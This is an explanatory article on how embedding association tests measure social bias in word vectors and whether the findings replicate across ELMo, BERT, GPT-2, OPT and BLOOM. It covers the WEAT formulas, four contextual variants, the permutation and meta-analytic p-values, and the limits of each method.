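# Do embedding bias findings replicate across model families? Association tests on ELMo, BERT, GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM

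## What an embedding association test measures

An embedding association test is a statistical test for social bias in a language model's word embeddings. An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers (a vector) that represents a word. Words that appear in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. The test takes two groups of words, such as men's and women's names, and compares how close each group is to two other sets of words, such as words for career and words for family. Researchers call a systematic difference between the groups a bias. Such a bias is a property of the vectors' geometry and does not by itself show that a product built on the model harms anyone.

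The earliest tests used static embeddings, such as GloVe and word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector. Later models produce contextual embeddings, in which a word's vector changes with the sentence around it. Several groups adapted the test to these models in different ways, and their results conflict. In *Mind Your Bias*, Husse and Spitz (2022) re-ran four of the adaptations on five contextual models (ELMo, BERT, GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM). Their comparison helps show whether a bias found in one model family also appears in another.

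### From reaction times to vectors

Embedding association tests take their design from the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a psychology test that infers a person's mental associations from how quickly they sort words. *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) introduced the IAT. A participant first practises sorting flower names to one key and insect names to another, then does the same with pleasant and unpleasant words. In the third step, all four categories share the two keys, for example with flowers and pleasant words on the left and insects and unpleasant words on the right. The fourth step swaps the keys for flowers and insects, and the fifth combines the swapped categories with the pleasant and unpleasant words again. If the participant sorts faster in one combined task than in the other, psychologists infer that the categories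 sharing a key in the faster task are more closely associated.

Among 32 students who took the Implicit Association Test (IAT), sorting was on average 167 milliseconds faster when flowers, rather than insects, shared a key with pleasant words. The effect size was 1.35 (0.8 is conventionally considered large), and a comparison of musical instruments with weapons gave 1.66. People were already known to prefer flowers to insects, so that comparison tested whether the method worked before the researchers applied it to ethnicity and race. The gap was larger for participants who did the easy combination first (223 milliseconds) than for those who did it second (129 milliseconds). IAT scores correlated only weakly (about 0.19 on average) with the same participants' questionnaire answers about their attitudes.

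Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted the IAT into the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). They replaced reaction time with the closeness of two word vectors and took their word lists from the psychological studies, dropping some names too rare in the training text. The target words represent the two things being compared, such as flowers and insects, while the attribute words represent two qualities, such as pleasant and unpleasant.

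Caliskan and colleagues point out a limit to the analogy between WEAT and the IAT. An IAT's statistics describe how its participants vary, but the "subjects" in WEAT are words. The vectors combine many people's writing into one set of numbers, so WEAT cannot measure how those people differ. An effect size of 1.5 from WEAT therefore does not mean the same thing as an effect size of 1.5 from an IAT.

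### The formulas

Closeness here means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The lengths of the vectors drop out. Call the two target sets X and Y, which must hold the same number of words, and call the attribute sets A and B. Each single word w gets an association score:

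s(w, A, B) = (mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A) − (mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B)

A positive s means that w lies closer, on average, to A than to B. The effect size d compares the two target sets:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

Researchers conventionally order the sets so that a positive d indicates an association in the stereotyped or expected direction, such as flowers with pleasant terms or male names with career terms.

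The p-value comes from a permutation test. The test pools the target words, splits them into two equal halves in every possible way, and for each split subtracts the sum of s over one half from the sum over the other. The p-value is the share of splits that give a result at least as large as the real grouping does. The 2017 text describes shuffling the attribute words, but its formula shuffles the targets, and later work follows the formula. With 25 words in each set, there are trillions of splits. According to Husse and Spitz, the original implementation therefore capped the number of splits at 100,000 and fitted a normal curve to the results, which is how a published p can be as small as 10⁻⁸.

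A small p-value means that few arbitrary groupings of the same words would produce as strong a separation. It does not show whether the result would hold with other names, another body of text or a new training run.

### A worked example

If X contains two words with s = 0.30 and 0.10, and Y contains two words with s = −0.10 and −0.30, the set means are 0.20 and −0.20, a gap of 0.40. The mean of all four values is zero, so the variance is the average of their squares (0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09), which is 0.05. The standard deviation is 0.224, so d = 0.40 / 0.224 = 1.79.

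By the usual conventions that is a very large effect, yet it is not significant. Four words split into two pairs in six ways, and only the real grouping reaches the observed difference, so p is 1 in 6. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019) point out in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* that a large effect size does not guarantee greater significance under a permutation test. The number of words limits how small p can be. Sets of eight allow 12,870 splits, so p cannot fall below 1 in 12,870, or about 0.00008. Sets of six allow 924, for a minimum of about 0.001. Sets of four allow only 70, so they can never pass the threshold of 0.01 that Husse and Spitz apply. These minimums hold if the count includes ties with the real grouping. The formula in the 2017 paper counts only splits with a strictly larger difference, so a perfect separation gives a p of zero.

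Dividing all four values of s by 100 shrinks the gap to 0.004 and the standard deviation to 0.00224, but d is still 1.79. The effect size measures how far apart the two sets are relative to the spread of the words' s values, so the absolute size of the association cancels out.

The effect size d also cannot exceed 2. The variance of all the target words' scores equals the square of half the gap plus the average variance inside the two sets (in the example, 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05), so the standard deviation is always at least half the gap. d reaches 2 only when all the words within each set have the same score. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), the first draft of the WEAT paper, gives this maximum in a footnote. The IAT's effect size has no such limit, and one condition of the 1998 experiment produced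 2.30, so the labels "small", "medium" and "large" do not carry over exactly to the WEAT.

The exact value depends on the choice of standard deviation, which papers often don't specify. The ceiling of 2 assumes the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of words. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by one fewer. This gives 1.55 in the example. With 16 target words, the two versions differ by only about 3 percent.

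Because the raw size cancels, two models with similar d can differ greatly in raw association. Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), in *ML-EAT*, published the average cosines behind the scores for several models. On flowers and insects, GloVe has a d of 1.50, and GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, has 1.65. The raw difference in cosine, calculated from the rounded averages, is about 0.09 in GloVe and about 0.03 in GPT-2 XL. One cause of small raw differences in contextual models is anisotropy, the crowding of their vectors into a narrow range of directions.

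Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones. Suppose X and Y each contained one word with s = 0.30 and one with s = 0.10. All four words would lean towards A, but the set means would be equal and d would be zero. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) proves that d can be zero even when individual words have clear associations. *The SAME score* (2022) concludes that a high d is a reliable sign of bias, but a low d does not reliably show that bias is absent. If an effect does not appear in a second model, that model's vectors may still be far from neutral.

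### The original findings

Caliskan and colleagues ran ten tests on ready-made GloVe vectors of 300 numbers each, computed from 840 billion tokens (roughly, words) of web text. They then repeated all ten on word2vec vectors computed from about 100 billion tokens of Google News. The table lists the effect sizes beside those from the human studies and labels the tests C1 to C10, as Husse and Spitz do.

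| Code | Target words | Attribute words | IAT | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| C2 | Instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| C3 | European American, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| C4 | The same groups, names from a hiring study | Pleasant, unpleasant | – | 1.50 | 1.24 |
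| C5 | As C4 | Pleasant, unpleasant (shorter lists) | – | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| C6 | Male, female names | Career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| C7 | Mathematics, arts | Male, female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| C8 | Science, arts | Male, female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| C9 | Mental, physical disease | Temporary, permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| C10 | Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

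On GloVe, all ten effects point in the expected direction and are significant at the 0.05 level, the weakest being C7 with p = 0.018. Later studies of contextual models tried to replicate these findings. C1 serves as a check on the instrument, as it did in the IAT, because it involves no social group and has an answer that everyone accepts. If a test finds no link between flowers and pleasantness in a model, its failure to find race or gender bias in that model means very little.

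The names in C4 and C5 come from a field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent nearly 5,000 résumés to employers and varied only the applicants' names. Candidates with European American names were 50 percent more likely to get an interview. Caliskan and colleagues also compared their vectors with employment statistics and found that the vectors track real regularities in the world that the text describes. Across 50 occupations, the strength of the association between an occupation's word and female terms correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in that occupation in the United States in 2015.

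A positive d can occur even when both target sets lie closer to the same attribute set. In C10 on GloVe, the average cosines from Wolfe and colleagues show that young and old people's names both lie closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones. Young names have 0.20 with pleasant and 0.11 with unpleasant words, and old names have 0.07 and 0.02, so the difference is larger for young names. In C6, the male names are almost balanced between career (0.18) and family (0.16), while the female names are much closer to family (0.23) than to career (0.09). Only in C1 and C2, neither of which is a social test, is one target set significantly closer to one attribute set and the other significantly closer to its opposite.

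### The five contextual models

Husse and Spitz tested ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, the three models on which the adapted tests first appeared, and added two newer ones, OPT and BLOOM. *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases* (Guo and Caliskan, 2020) describes the make-up of the older three in detail.

| Model | Architecture | Training text | Direction of reading | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
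| ELMo | Two-layer recurrent network | Billion Word Benchmark, about 9 GB | Both ways | Standard, 94 million parameters |
| BERT | 12-layer transformer encoder | BookCorpus and English Wikipedia, about 16 GB | Both ways | Base, 110 million |
| GPT-2 | 12-layer transformer decoder | WebText (pages linked from Reddit), about 40 GB | Left to right | Small, 117 million |
| OPT | Transformer decoder | Mainly English web text, books and Reddit | Left to right | OPT-125M |
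| BLOOM | Transformer decoder | Text in many languages, and program code | Left to right | BLOOM-560M |

A recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary. A transformer relates each position in the sentence directly to others. In an encoder such as BERT, a word's vector depends on the whole sentence. In a decoder such as GPT-2, it depends only on that word and the words before it, so in "Amy is here" the words "is here" do not affect the vector for "Amy".

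OPT-125M and BLOOM-560M are the smallest releases in their families. Husse and Spitz preferred small versions to save time, money and energy, but results from these may not hold for the larger ones. The five models also differ in architecture, training text, reading direction and size, so if an effect appears in BERT but not in BLOOM, the comparison cannot show whether the cause is the multilingual training text, the reading direction or something else.

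This study reuses four of the ten original tests: C1, C3, C6 and C9. It also uses Occ, which compares how closely men's and women's names are associated with occupations such as mechanic and nurse. Dis compares how closely recommended ways of mentioning a disability ("a wheelchair user") and discouraged ones ("a wheelchair bound person") are associated with positive and negative traits. I1 and I2 compare European American men's names with African American women's names. I1 uses the stereotypes attached to each group, and I2 uses only those attached to the combination of race and gender but not to either alone.

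The word sets vary in quality. C9 has only six target words on each side, and Husse and Spitz object that the lists do not represent the intended concepts. The test compares "mental disease" words such as "sad", "gloomy" and "tearful" with words such as "influenza" and "cancer". A positive C9 result in a new model would therefore reflect associations with moods and illnesses more than attitudes to mental illness.

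### Three meanings of replication

Whether a bias finding "replicates" can mean at least three things, and a result can pass on one count and fail on another.

Rerunning an association test on the same static vectors reproduces the published number. Wolfe and colleagues reran all ten tests on the same GloVe vectors, and every effect size came within 0.01 of the published one. One would hope for this agreement, since the vectors and word lists are fixed and the analyst has almost nothing left to choose. With a contextual model, the analyst must also choose a sentence to put the word in, a layer to read the vector from, and a rule for words that the model splits into pieces, so two teams can follow the same formula and get different numbers. A failure to reproduce a result on the same model therefore suggests a problem with the procedure or the code, which should be ruled out before drawing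 conclusions about bias.

The word2vec results were the earliest test of whether an effect keeps its sign in another model. Nine of the ten effects were positive and significant at the 0.05 level. The race effect in C3 shrank from 1.41 to 0.58, and the age effect in C10 disappeared. Caliskan and colleagues suspected that rare words were the cause, because the news corpus is much smaller, many of the names seldom occur in it, and vectors for rare words are noisy. For each set of vectors, they had also dropped the words it lacked, so the lists were not always identical. Even between two static embeddings, the tests that relied on names were the fragile ones, except for C6, which uses very common first names.

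*Does the ranking of models hold?* This question requires the most of the measure, because a d of 1.2 in one model has to represent more bias than a d of 0.6 in another. Guo and Caliskan ranked ELMo as the most biased of their models, followed by BERT, GPT (the predecessor of GPT-2) and GPT-2, and observed that bias fell as the models' vectors became more dependent on context. Even the two static embeddings have no consistent order, since word2vec scores higher than GloVe on three of the ten tests, lower on six and the same on one.

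The score's use has also changed. WEAT began as a way to show that word vectors reproduce human associations, but later researchers used it to predict bias, as Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) note in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They found no reliable correlation between such scores and the bias of systems built on the vectors. *The SAME score* likewise argues that WEAT can prove that a bias is present but is not enough to compare the amount of bias in two embeddings, because d depends on the spread within each target set. To say that ELMo is more biased than GPT-2, one would also need the raw cosines, or some reason to think that the spread is similar in both.

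## Four ways to run the test on contextual models

A contextual model gives "orchid" a different vector in each sentence, so researchers must choose the sentences, which numbers to read from the model, and how to combine the results before they can compute d.

Four research groups ran the test differently. May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, compared the vectors of whole sentences. Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, used the same sentences but took the vector of the tested word. Guo and Caliskan replaced the artificial sentences with thousands of real ones. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* used the probabilities that BERT assigns to words instead of vectors.

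| Variant | Sentences | What represents "orchid" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| s-SEAT | Short templates | The vector of the whole sentence | One d |
| w-SEAT | The same templates | The vector of the word inside the sentence | One d |
| CEAT | Random Reddit comments | The vector of the word inside the comment | A weighted average of 10,000 values of d |
| LPBS | Templates with blanks | The probability that BERT fills a blank with the word | One d, calculated over the attribute words |

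Husse and Spitz explain the variants with a miniature version of the flowers and insects test, C1. The targets are "orchid" and "termite", and the attributes are "pleasurable" and "filthy" (the C1 lists themselves contain the nouns "pleasure" and "filth"). With static vectors, the top half of the formula for d becomes:

[cos(orchid, pleasurable) − cos(orchid, filthy)] − [cos(termite, pleasurable) − cos(termite, filthy)]

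The result should be positive. A real test needs more words. With only two scores, the standard deviation is always the same fraction of the gap between them, so the effect size d has the same magnitude whatever the vectors are (1.41 with the sample standard deviation, 2 with the population version), and only its sign can vary.

### s-SEAT: comparing whole sentences

May and colleagues call their method the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). Husse and Spitz add the "s" to distinguish it from the word-level version. The researcher inserts each word into templates that carry almost no meaning, such as "This is an orchid", "Here is a termite" and "They are filthy". These templates are meant to capture what the model associates with the word itself and exclude the contexts in which the word usually appears.

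The model then turns each sentence into a single vector. For ELMo, May and colleagues average the vectors of all the tokens and add up the layers. For GPT they take the vector of the last token, the only one that reflects the whole sentence. For BERT they take the vector of a special marker placed before every sentence, which can serve as a summary. The formula is then the same as in WEAT, with sentences in place of words. "This is an orchid" and "The orchid is here" are two separate members of the flower set.

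The templates put each personal name into eight sentences, so the 32 names on each side of C3 become 256 sentences. A countable noun such as "caress" fits fourteen templates, while an adjective such as "soft" fits three. Because the formula averages over sentences, a countable noun in a mixed attribute list counts for several times as much as an adjective.

More sentences also make it easier to reach significance. May and colleagues found that sentence versions of the tests were significant more often than single-word versions, even though their effect sizes tended to be smaller. For the Universal Sentence Encoder, one of the seven models they tested, the race effect in C3 was 0.52 and not significant with bare names, but 0.32 and significant at 0.01 with sentences. The permutation test shuffles the 512 sentences as if they were independent, but each name appears in eight sentences that differ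 only in the filler around it, so some of the added significance comes from counting the same names repeatedly.

May and colleagues calculated p differently from the original WEAT. Their data did not always follow a normal curve, so they tested every split of the targets when there were 100,000 or fewer. When there were more, they sampled 99,999 splits and counted one more as a tie, so p cannot fall below 0.00001. They also corrected for the number of tests they ran.

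On C1, which checks that the test works, the sentence version gave effect sizes of 0.42 for ELMo, 0.81 for GPT and 0.62 for BERT-large, all significant after the correction. Averaged GloVe vectors gave 1.56 on the same sentences. None of the three contextual models had a significant effect on C3 (race) or C6 (gender and career), where averaged GloVe vectors gave 0.52 and 1.74. May and colleagues warned against concluding that the newer models were less biased, because nobody had trained them to avoid bias and the test can detect bias but not rule it out.

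Some of the p-values also made little sense. C7 and C8 compare mathematics and science, respectively, with the arts, and their word sets are the same size, so one would expect similar results. For BERT, p was 0.00001 on C7 and 0.14 on C8. For GPT it was 0.89 and 0.0001. The three race tests, C3 to C5, use progressively smaller word sets, so p should rise from one to the next. For ELMo it fell, from 1 to 0.97 to 0.0001. (Husse and Spitz later found a coding error behind the ELMo scores, but it does not affect BERT or GPT.)

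May and colleagues offered two explanations. The templates may carry more meaning for the models than for a human reader, or cosine similarity may be a poor measure of sentence similarity in these models. They concluded that either way, the words in a set such as "pleasant" did not form a coherent concept for the models, and a result might not hold for other words that express the same idea.

Using whole sentences also allowed May and colleagues to adapt a psychological experiment on the "double bind" that women face in jobs stereotyped as male. Women who clearly succeed are rated less likable than equally successful men, and women whose success is uncertain are rated less competent. The test sentences were deliberately meaningful, such as "Amy is an engineer with superior technical skills". After correction, neither the engineer sentences nor any of the likability tests gave a significant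 result. Some of the older models did associate women's names with incompetence, but only in versions of the test that didn't mention engineering, so the job was not the cause.

### w-SEAT: the word inside the sentence

A sentence vector for "This is an orchid" combines information about "orchid" with information about the words around it. Tan and Celis suspected that this mixing hides bias, so they ran the same templates but took only the vector at the position of "orchid". They kept the rest of the procedure the same and reused May and colleagues' code, including its ELMo error.

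In models that read from left to right, a word's vector can't reflect the words after it. GPT-2 therefore produces the same vector for "Adam" in "Adam is here", "Adam is there" and "Adam is a person". If the model splits a word into several tokens, Tan and Celis use the vector of the first. Suppose that GPT-2 splits "termite" into "ter" and "mite". The vector at "ter" then contains no information about "mite", and any other word starting with "ter" as its first token would get the same vector in the same template. Guo and Caliskan use the last token for this reason.

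Tan and Celis ran 92 tests on each contextual model and reported the share that was significant at 0.01 with a positive effect. The tests used bare words, sentence vectors, and the new word-in-sentence method, so each share combines results from all three. They ran only 60 tests on GloVe, which has no contextual vectors.

| Model | Gender | Race | Race and gender combined | Disability and age | All tests |
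|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 73% | 60% | 29% | 75% | 58% |
| ELMo | 3% | 10% | 10% | 17% | 8% |
| BERT base | 32% | 58% | 71% | 0% | 48% |
| BERT large | 12% | 58% | 38% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT | 35% | 39% | 33% | 17% | 35% |
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 24% | 42% | 29% | 33% | 32% |
| GPT-2, 345 million parameters | 15% | 42% | 10% | 17% | 23% |

At a threshold of 0.01, chance would produce about one significant result in 92 tests, and every model exceeded that level. Race tests were significant more often than gender tests in all the contextual models, and Tan and Celis suggest that racial bias may be the more serious problem. The larger versions of BERT and GPT-2 had lower shares of significant results than the smaller ones, but Tan and Celis drew no firm conclusion from only two sizes of each.

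They also report that every significant effect was positive. The one-sided test guarantees this, because an effect in the opposite direction gets a high p-value however strong it is. For example, GPT's sentence vectors gave an effect size of −1.57 on the likability version of the double bind, which is very large but counts as not significant. The shares therefore leave out reversed associations.

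The choice of vector often determined whether a test found a significant effect. In 93 combinations of test and model, at least one of the two vectors from the template sentences gave a significant effect. Both did in 35 of them, only the word's vector did in 34, and only the sentence's did in 24. This is discouraging for replication, because even with the same sentences and the same model, fewer than four in ten of the biases detected with either vector were detected with both. Tan and Celis recommend using both vectors.

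The C1 scores are a reason for caution about the GPT-2 results. With word-in-sentence vectors, BERT base scored 1.00 on C1, the flowers and insects test, but the two versions of GPT-2 scored −0.11 and 0.05. The same versions scored 0.63 and 1.22 on C3, which uses names as targets and nearly the same pleasant and unpleasant words. If those words do not separate flowers from insects in GPT-2, it is unclear whether they measure pleasantness when the targets are names.

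Tan and Celis also searched the training text for the source of the gender effects. In BookCorpus, on which OpenAI trained GPT, fewer than 1 percent of the sentences with "he" or "she" (or their other forms) also contained one of the stereotyped occupation words. In Wikipedia, part of BERT's training text, 5 to 7 percent did. The effect sizes on Occ, the test of names and occupations, followed the same order, with 0.10 for GPT, 0.27 for the smaller GPT-2 and 0.98 for BERT base. ELMo's score of −0.27 did not fit the pattern, but it comes from the faulty code.

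### CEAT: thousands of real sentences

Whether a model shows a stereotype can depend on the sentence. In Guo and Caliskan's example, BERT completes "Men excel in" with "science" and "Women excel in" with "sports", but it completes both "is known for his" and "is known for her" with "wit". A handful of templates covers very few of the possible contexts. If each of 20 words can appear in just two sentences, there are 1,048,576 ways to choose one sentence per word, each with its own d.

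The Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) samples from these combinations. Guo and Caliskan collected sentences containing the test words from 500 million Reddit comments posted in 2014. For each draw, they picked a random comment for every target and attribute word, such as one containing "orchid" and another containing "termite". They then took each word's vector from its comment and calculated d as usual. They repeated this 10,000 times, picking comments at random again for each draw. If a word appeared in fewer than 10,000 comments, they reused some of them.

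To combine the draws, they borrow a random-effects model from meta-analysis, the branch of statistics that pools the results of separate studies. Such a model assumes that the true effect varies from study to study. Here each draw plays the part of a study. With dᵢ as the effect size of draw i, the combined effect size (CES) is:

CES = Σ vᵢdᵢ / Σ vᵢ, where vᵢ = 1 / (Vᵢ + σ²)

Vᵢ is the variance within a draw, and σ² is the variance between draws. Guo and Caliskan estimate σ² from the scatter of the effect sizes:

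σ² = (Q − (N − 1)) / c, or 0 if Q is less than N − 1

N is the number of draws, Wᵢ = 1 / Vᵢ, and c = ΣWᵢ − ΣWᵢ² / ΣWᵢ. Q is the sum of the squared distances of the dᵢ from their weighted mean, each multiplied by Wᵢ. If the draws differed only as much as expected from the Vᵢ, Q would be about N − 1 and σ² about zero.

Guo and Caliskan set Vᵢ to the variance of the words' association scores, whereas a meta-analysis normally uses the sampling variance of each study's effect size. Association scores are differences between cosines, so their variance is small. For C1 on GloVe, the published averages imply a standard deviation of about 0.06, or a variance of 0.0036. If the effect sizes vary between draws with a standard deviation of 0.5, σ² is about 0.25, roughly 70 times that Vᵢ. All draws then get almost the same weight, and the combined effect size is close to a plain average.

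Guo and Caliskan ran C1 to C10 and four tests on race and gender combined. The table gives the results most relevant to later comparisons and the average over all fourteen tests.

| Test | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: flowers and insects | 1.40 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.14 |
| C2: instruments and weapons | 1.56 | 0.94 | 1.12 | −0.27 |
| C3: race | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| C6: gender and career | 1.27 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
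| C9: illness | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| I1: race and gender combined | 1.24 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| I2: combined, without shared stereotypes | 1.25 | 0.67 | −0.09 | 0.02 |
| Average of all 14 tests | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.22 | −0.04 |

Of the fourteen effects, all are positive in ELMo, twelve in BERT, eleven in GPT and six in GPT-2. The combined tests gave larger effects than the race tests in ELMo and BERT. The average effects follow Guo and Caliskan's ranking, with ELMo highest and GPT-2 lowest. ELMo had ranked last among the contextual models in Tan and Celis's study, whose scores were faulty.

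GPT-2 ranks lowest, but its low scores on race and gender are weak evidence that it is less biased, because CEAT barely detects any of the expected associations in this model, including harmless ones. GPT-2 scores only 0.14 on flowers and insects and has the wrong sign on instruments and weapons, the two tests whose expected results everyone accepts.

Guo and Caliskan explain the ranking by how strongly each model adapts a word's vector to its sentence. They cite Kawin Ethayarajh, who compared the vectors that one word receives in different sentences. After a correction for anisotropy, these vectors were most alike in ELMo, less alike in BERT and least alike in GPT-2. On Guo and Caliskan's account, a vector that changes more with context keeps less of the word's general associations, so the effect sizes from different draws vary more and their average moves towards zero. Of the four models,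 GPT-2's effect sizes did vary most and ELMo's least.

The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Ethayarajh's comparison did not include GPT, so the match covers only three models, and three models in random order would match a given ranking one time in six. Guo and Caliskan also summed the vectors from all layers for ELMo but used only the top layer for the other models, where vectors depend most on context. ELMo's higher scores could be partly due to that difference. When Husse and Spitz added OPT and BLOOM, they saw no relation between bias and contextualization.

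Even if the explanation is right, it applies only to the average over contexts. Many draws with strong effects in opposite directions can produce a combined effect size near zero, and such a model could still produce stereotyped text in particular sentences.

**What CEAT's p-value measures.** With randomly sampled sentences, all 56 combinations of test and model were significant at the 0.05 level, most with p below 10⁻³⁰. Guo and Caliskan conclude that every model they studied contains biased representations. The p-value comes from dividing the combined effect size by its standard error (SE):

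SE = √(1 / Σ vᵢ)

p = 2 × [1 − Φ(|CES / SE|)]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the test is two-sided, so negative effects can also be significant. The sum in the standard error has one term per draw, so more draws make the sum larger and the standard error smaller. If the variance within draws is negligible and the effect sizes have a between-draw standard deviation of 0.5, each weight is 1 / 0.25 = 4. With 10,000 draws, the weights add up to 40,000 and the standard error is 0.005. An effect size of 0.02, which is negligible by any convention, is then four standard errors from zero, with a p of about 0.00006. With 1,000 draws, the same effect has a p of about 0.2. With a million draws, an effect size of 0.002 would be as significant as 0.02 is with 10,000. Because the researcher chooses the number of draws, almost any nonzero effect can be made significant with enough computing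 time.

Some published effects are statistically significant but close to zero. GPT's effect on C4, a race test, is 0.01 with p below 0.01. When Guo and Caliskan repeated their tests with 1,000 draws, five results lost their significance, although no effect size changed by as much as 0.1. Three of the five originally had effect sizes of 0.01 or −0.01.

Even a tiny p-value does not guarantee that an effect will keep its sign when the test is rerun. Guo and Caliskan ran each test twice, once with sentences sampled at random for each model and once with the same sentences for all models. On C3, GPT-2 scored −0.19 in the first run and 0.09 in the second. On C8, BERT scored −0.07 and then 0.17. All four results have p below 10⁻³⁰. The standard error did not account for whatever caused the difference between the runs.

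The formula also ignores uncertainty from the choice of words. Every draw uses the same names and attributes, and only the comments around them change, so a result based on eight men's and eight women's names still depends on those sixteen names after 10,000 draws. WEAT's p at least depends on how consistently the words separate the two groups, but in CEAT a single unusual name can shift all the draws in the same direction, and p will be small.

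Significance under CEAT in every model is therefore weak evidence that a bias replicates. The sign and size of the effect are more informative. Guo and Caliskan's gender-career effect is large in ELMo and BERT and small but positive in GPT and GPT-2, while their race effect in C3 has one sign in ELMo and BERT and the opposite sign in GPT and GPT-2.

### LPBS: filling in a blank

The log probability bias score (LPBS) uses BERT's own predictions. Google trained BERT to guess words hidden from a sentence, so a researcher can hide a word and read off how probable BERT considers each candidate. For the attribute "filthy", the steps are:

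1. Give BERT the sentence "The ___ is filthy" and record the probability of "orchid" in the blank (p_target).
2. Hide the attribute as well, giving "The ___ is ___", and record the probability of "orchid" in the first blank (p_prior).
3. Calculate the association, log(p_target / p_prior).
4. Do the same for "termite" and subtract its association from that of "orchid".

The second step corrects for the fact that some words are more probable than others in any sentence. Suppose that BERT gives "orchid" a probability of 0.0002 in "The ___ is filthy" and "termite" only 0.0001. That seems to link orchids with filth. But if the probabilities with both words hidden are 0.0004 and 0.00002, the word "filthy" has halved the probability of "orchid" and multiplied that of "termite" by five. The score for "filthy" is log(0.5) − log(5) = −2.30, using natural logarithms, which points towards termites. If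 "pleasurable" doubles the probability of "orchid" and halves that of "termite", its score is log(2) − log(0.5) = 1.39. The gap between the two attributes is 3.69, in the expected direction. (The probabilities are invented for illustration.)

For full word sets, Husse and Spitz write the score of an attribute word w as follows, with the sums running over the target words in X and Y:

b(w) = log(Σ p_target over X / Σ p_prior over X) − log(Σ p_target over Y / Σ p_prior over Y)

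d = (mean of b over A − mean of b over B) / (standard deviation of b over A and B together)

LPBS scores each attribute word, and its permutation test shuffles the attribute words. The three cosine variants score the target words instead. An LPBS of 1 is therefore measured against the spread of scores across attribute words, while a WEAT effect size of 1 is measured against the spread across target words.

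In the original experiment, the researchers replaced the lists of flowers and insects, which included "orchid" and "termite", with "flower", "flowers", "insect" and "insects". They also replaced the names in C3 with "black" and "white", and the gender words with "he", "she", "boys", "girls", "men" and "women". They said that many of the words they replaced made the sentences ungrammatical and therefore very improbable. Husse and Spitz reject that explanation because "This tulip is nice" is as grammatical as "This flower is nice". Some of the replaced words also pose a technical problem, because BERT fills a blank with a single token and cannot directly assign a probability to a word that it splits into several.

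Husse and Spitz could run LPBS only on BERT. In "The ___ is filthy", the informative word comes after the blank, where the left-to-right models GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM cannot use it. ELMo reads in both directions, but with two separate predictors, neither of which sees both sides of a blank. Husse and Spitz think the method could probably be adapted to left-to-right models, but its original form cannot show whether a bias in BERT also exists in another model family.

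*Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* reports LPBS results alongside cosine tests on BERT and GloVe. An asterisk marks significance at the 0.01 level.

| Test | GloVe, cosine | BERT, cosine | BERT, LPBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: flowers and insects | 1.54* | 0.67 | 0.87* |
| C3: race | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.89* |
| C6: gender and career | 1.81* | 0.50 | 1.13* |
| C7: mathematics and arts | 1.06 | 0.68 | 0.85* |
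| C8: science and arts | 1.25* | 0.88 | 0.96* |

The researchers concluded that LPBS is more sensitive to BERT's biases than cosine similarity. The race result supports this less clearly than the significance levels suggest, because the cosine effect is larger. For the cosine tests, they removed all target words missing from BERT's vocabulary, which left only five African American names. After the same cut, the race effect in GloVe was no longer significant, though Caliskan and colleagues had found it significant with the full list. LPBS shuffles the much longer lists of pleasant and unpleasant words, so it can reach a low p-value more easily.

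C6 is a better comparison because BERT's vocabulary contains all sixteen names. The cosine test gave 0.50 and LPBS gave 1.13, but the LPBS run used pronouns and group words instead of the names, so the two runs differed in both method and word list.

The researchers also applied the score to long lists of job titles, skills and character traits, this time comparing "he" with "she". BERT associated 88.5 percent of the titles of highly paid jobs more strongly with "he", along with 80.0 percent of the positive traits and 78.9 percent of the negative ones. Since the percentages for positive and negative traits are almost equal, much of this must be a general skew towards "he" that the prior correction does not remove. The effect size d is less affected by this skew, because it subtracts one attribute set from the other, which cancels out any skew they share.

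## Do the published results come back on the same models?

If BERT shows a bias that BLOOM does not, the two models may differ, or the published BERT result may have been wrong. To check the published results, Husse and Spitz reran each variant of the test on the models its inventors had used.

### The set-up of the repeat

Husse and Spitz wrote their own versions of s-SEAT, w-SEAT, CEAT and LPBS. They ran the first three, which are cosine-based, with eight word-set tests on five models, producing 120 scores. They ran LPBS only on BERT. Only 41 of the 120 scores can be compared with an earlier published score. OPT and BLOOM have no earlier scores because they had not been tested this way before. GPT-2 has none for s-SEAT because May and colleagues had tested its predecessor, GPT.

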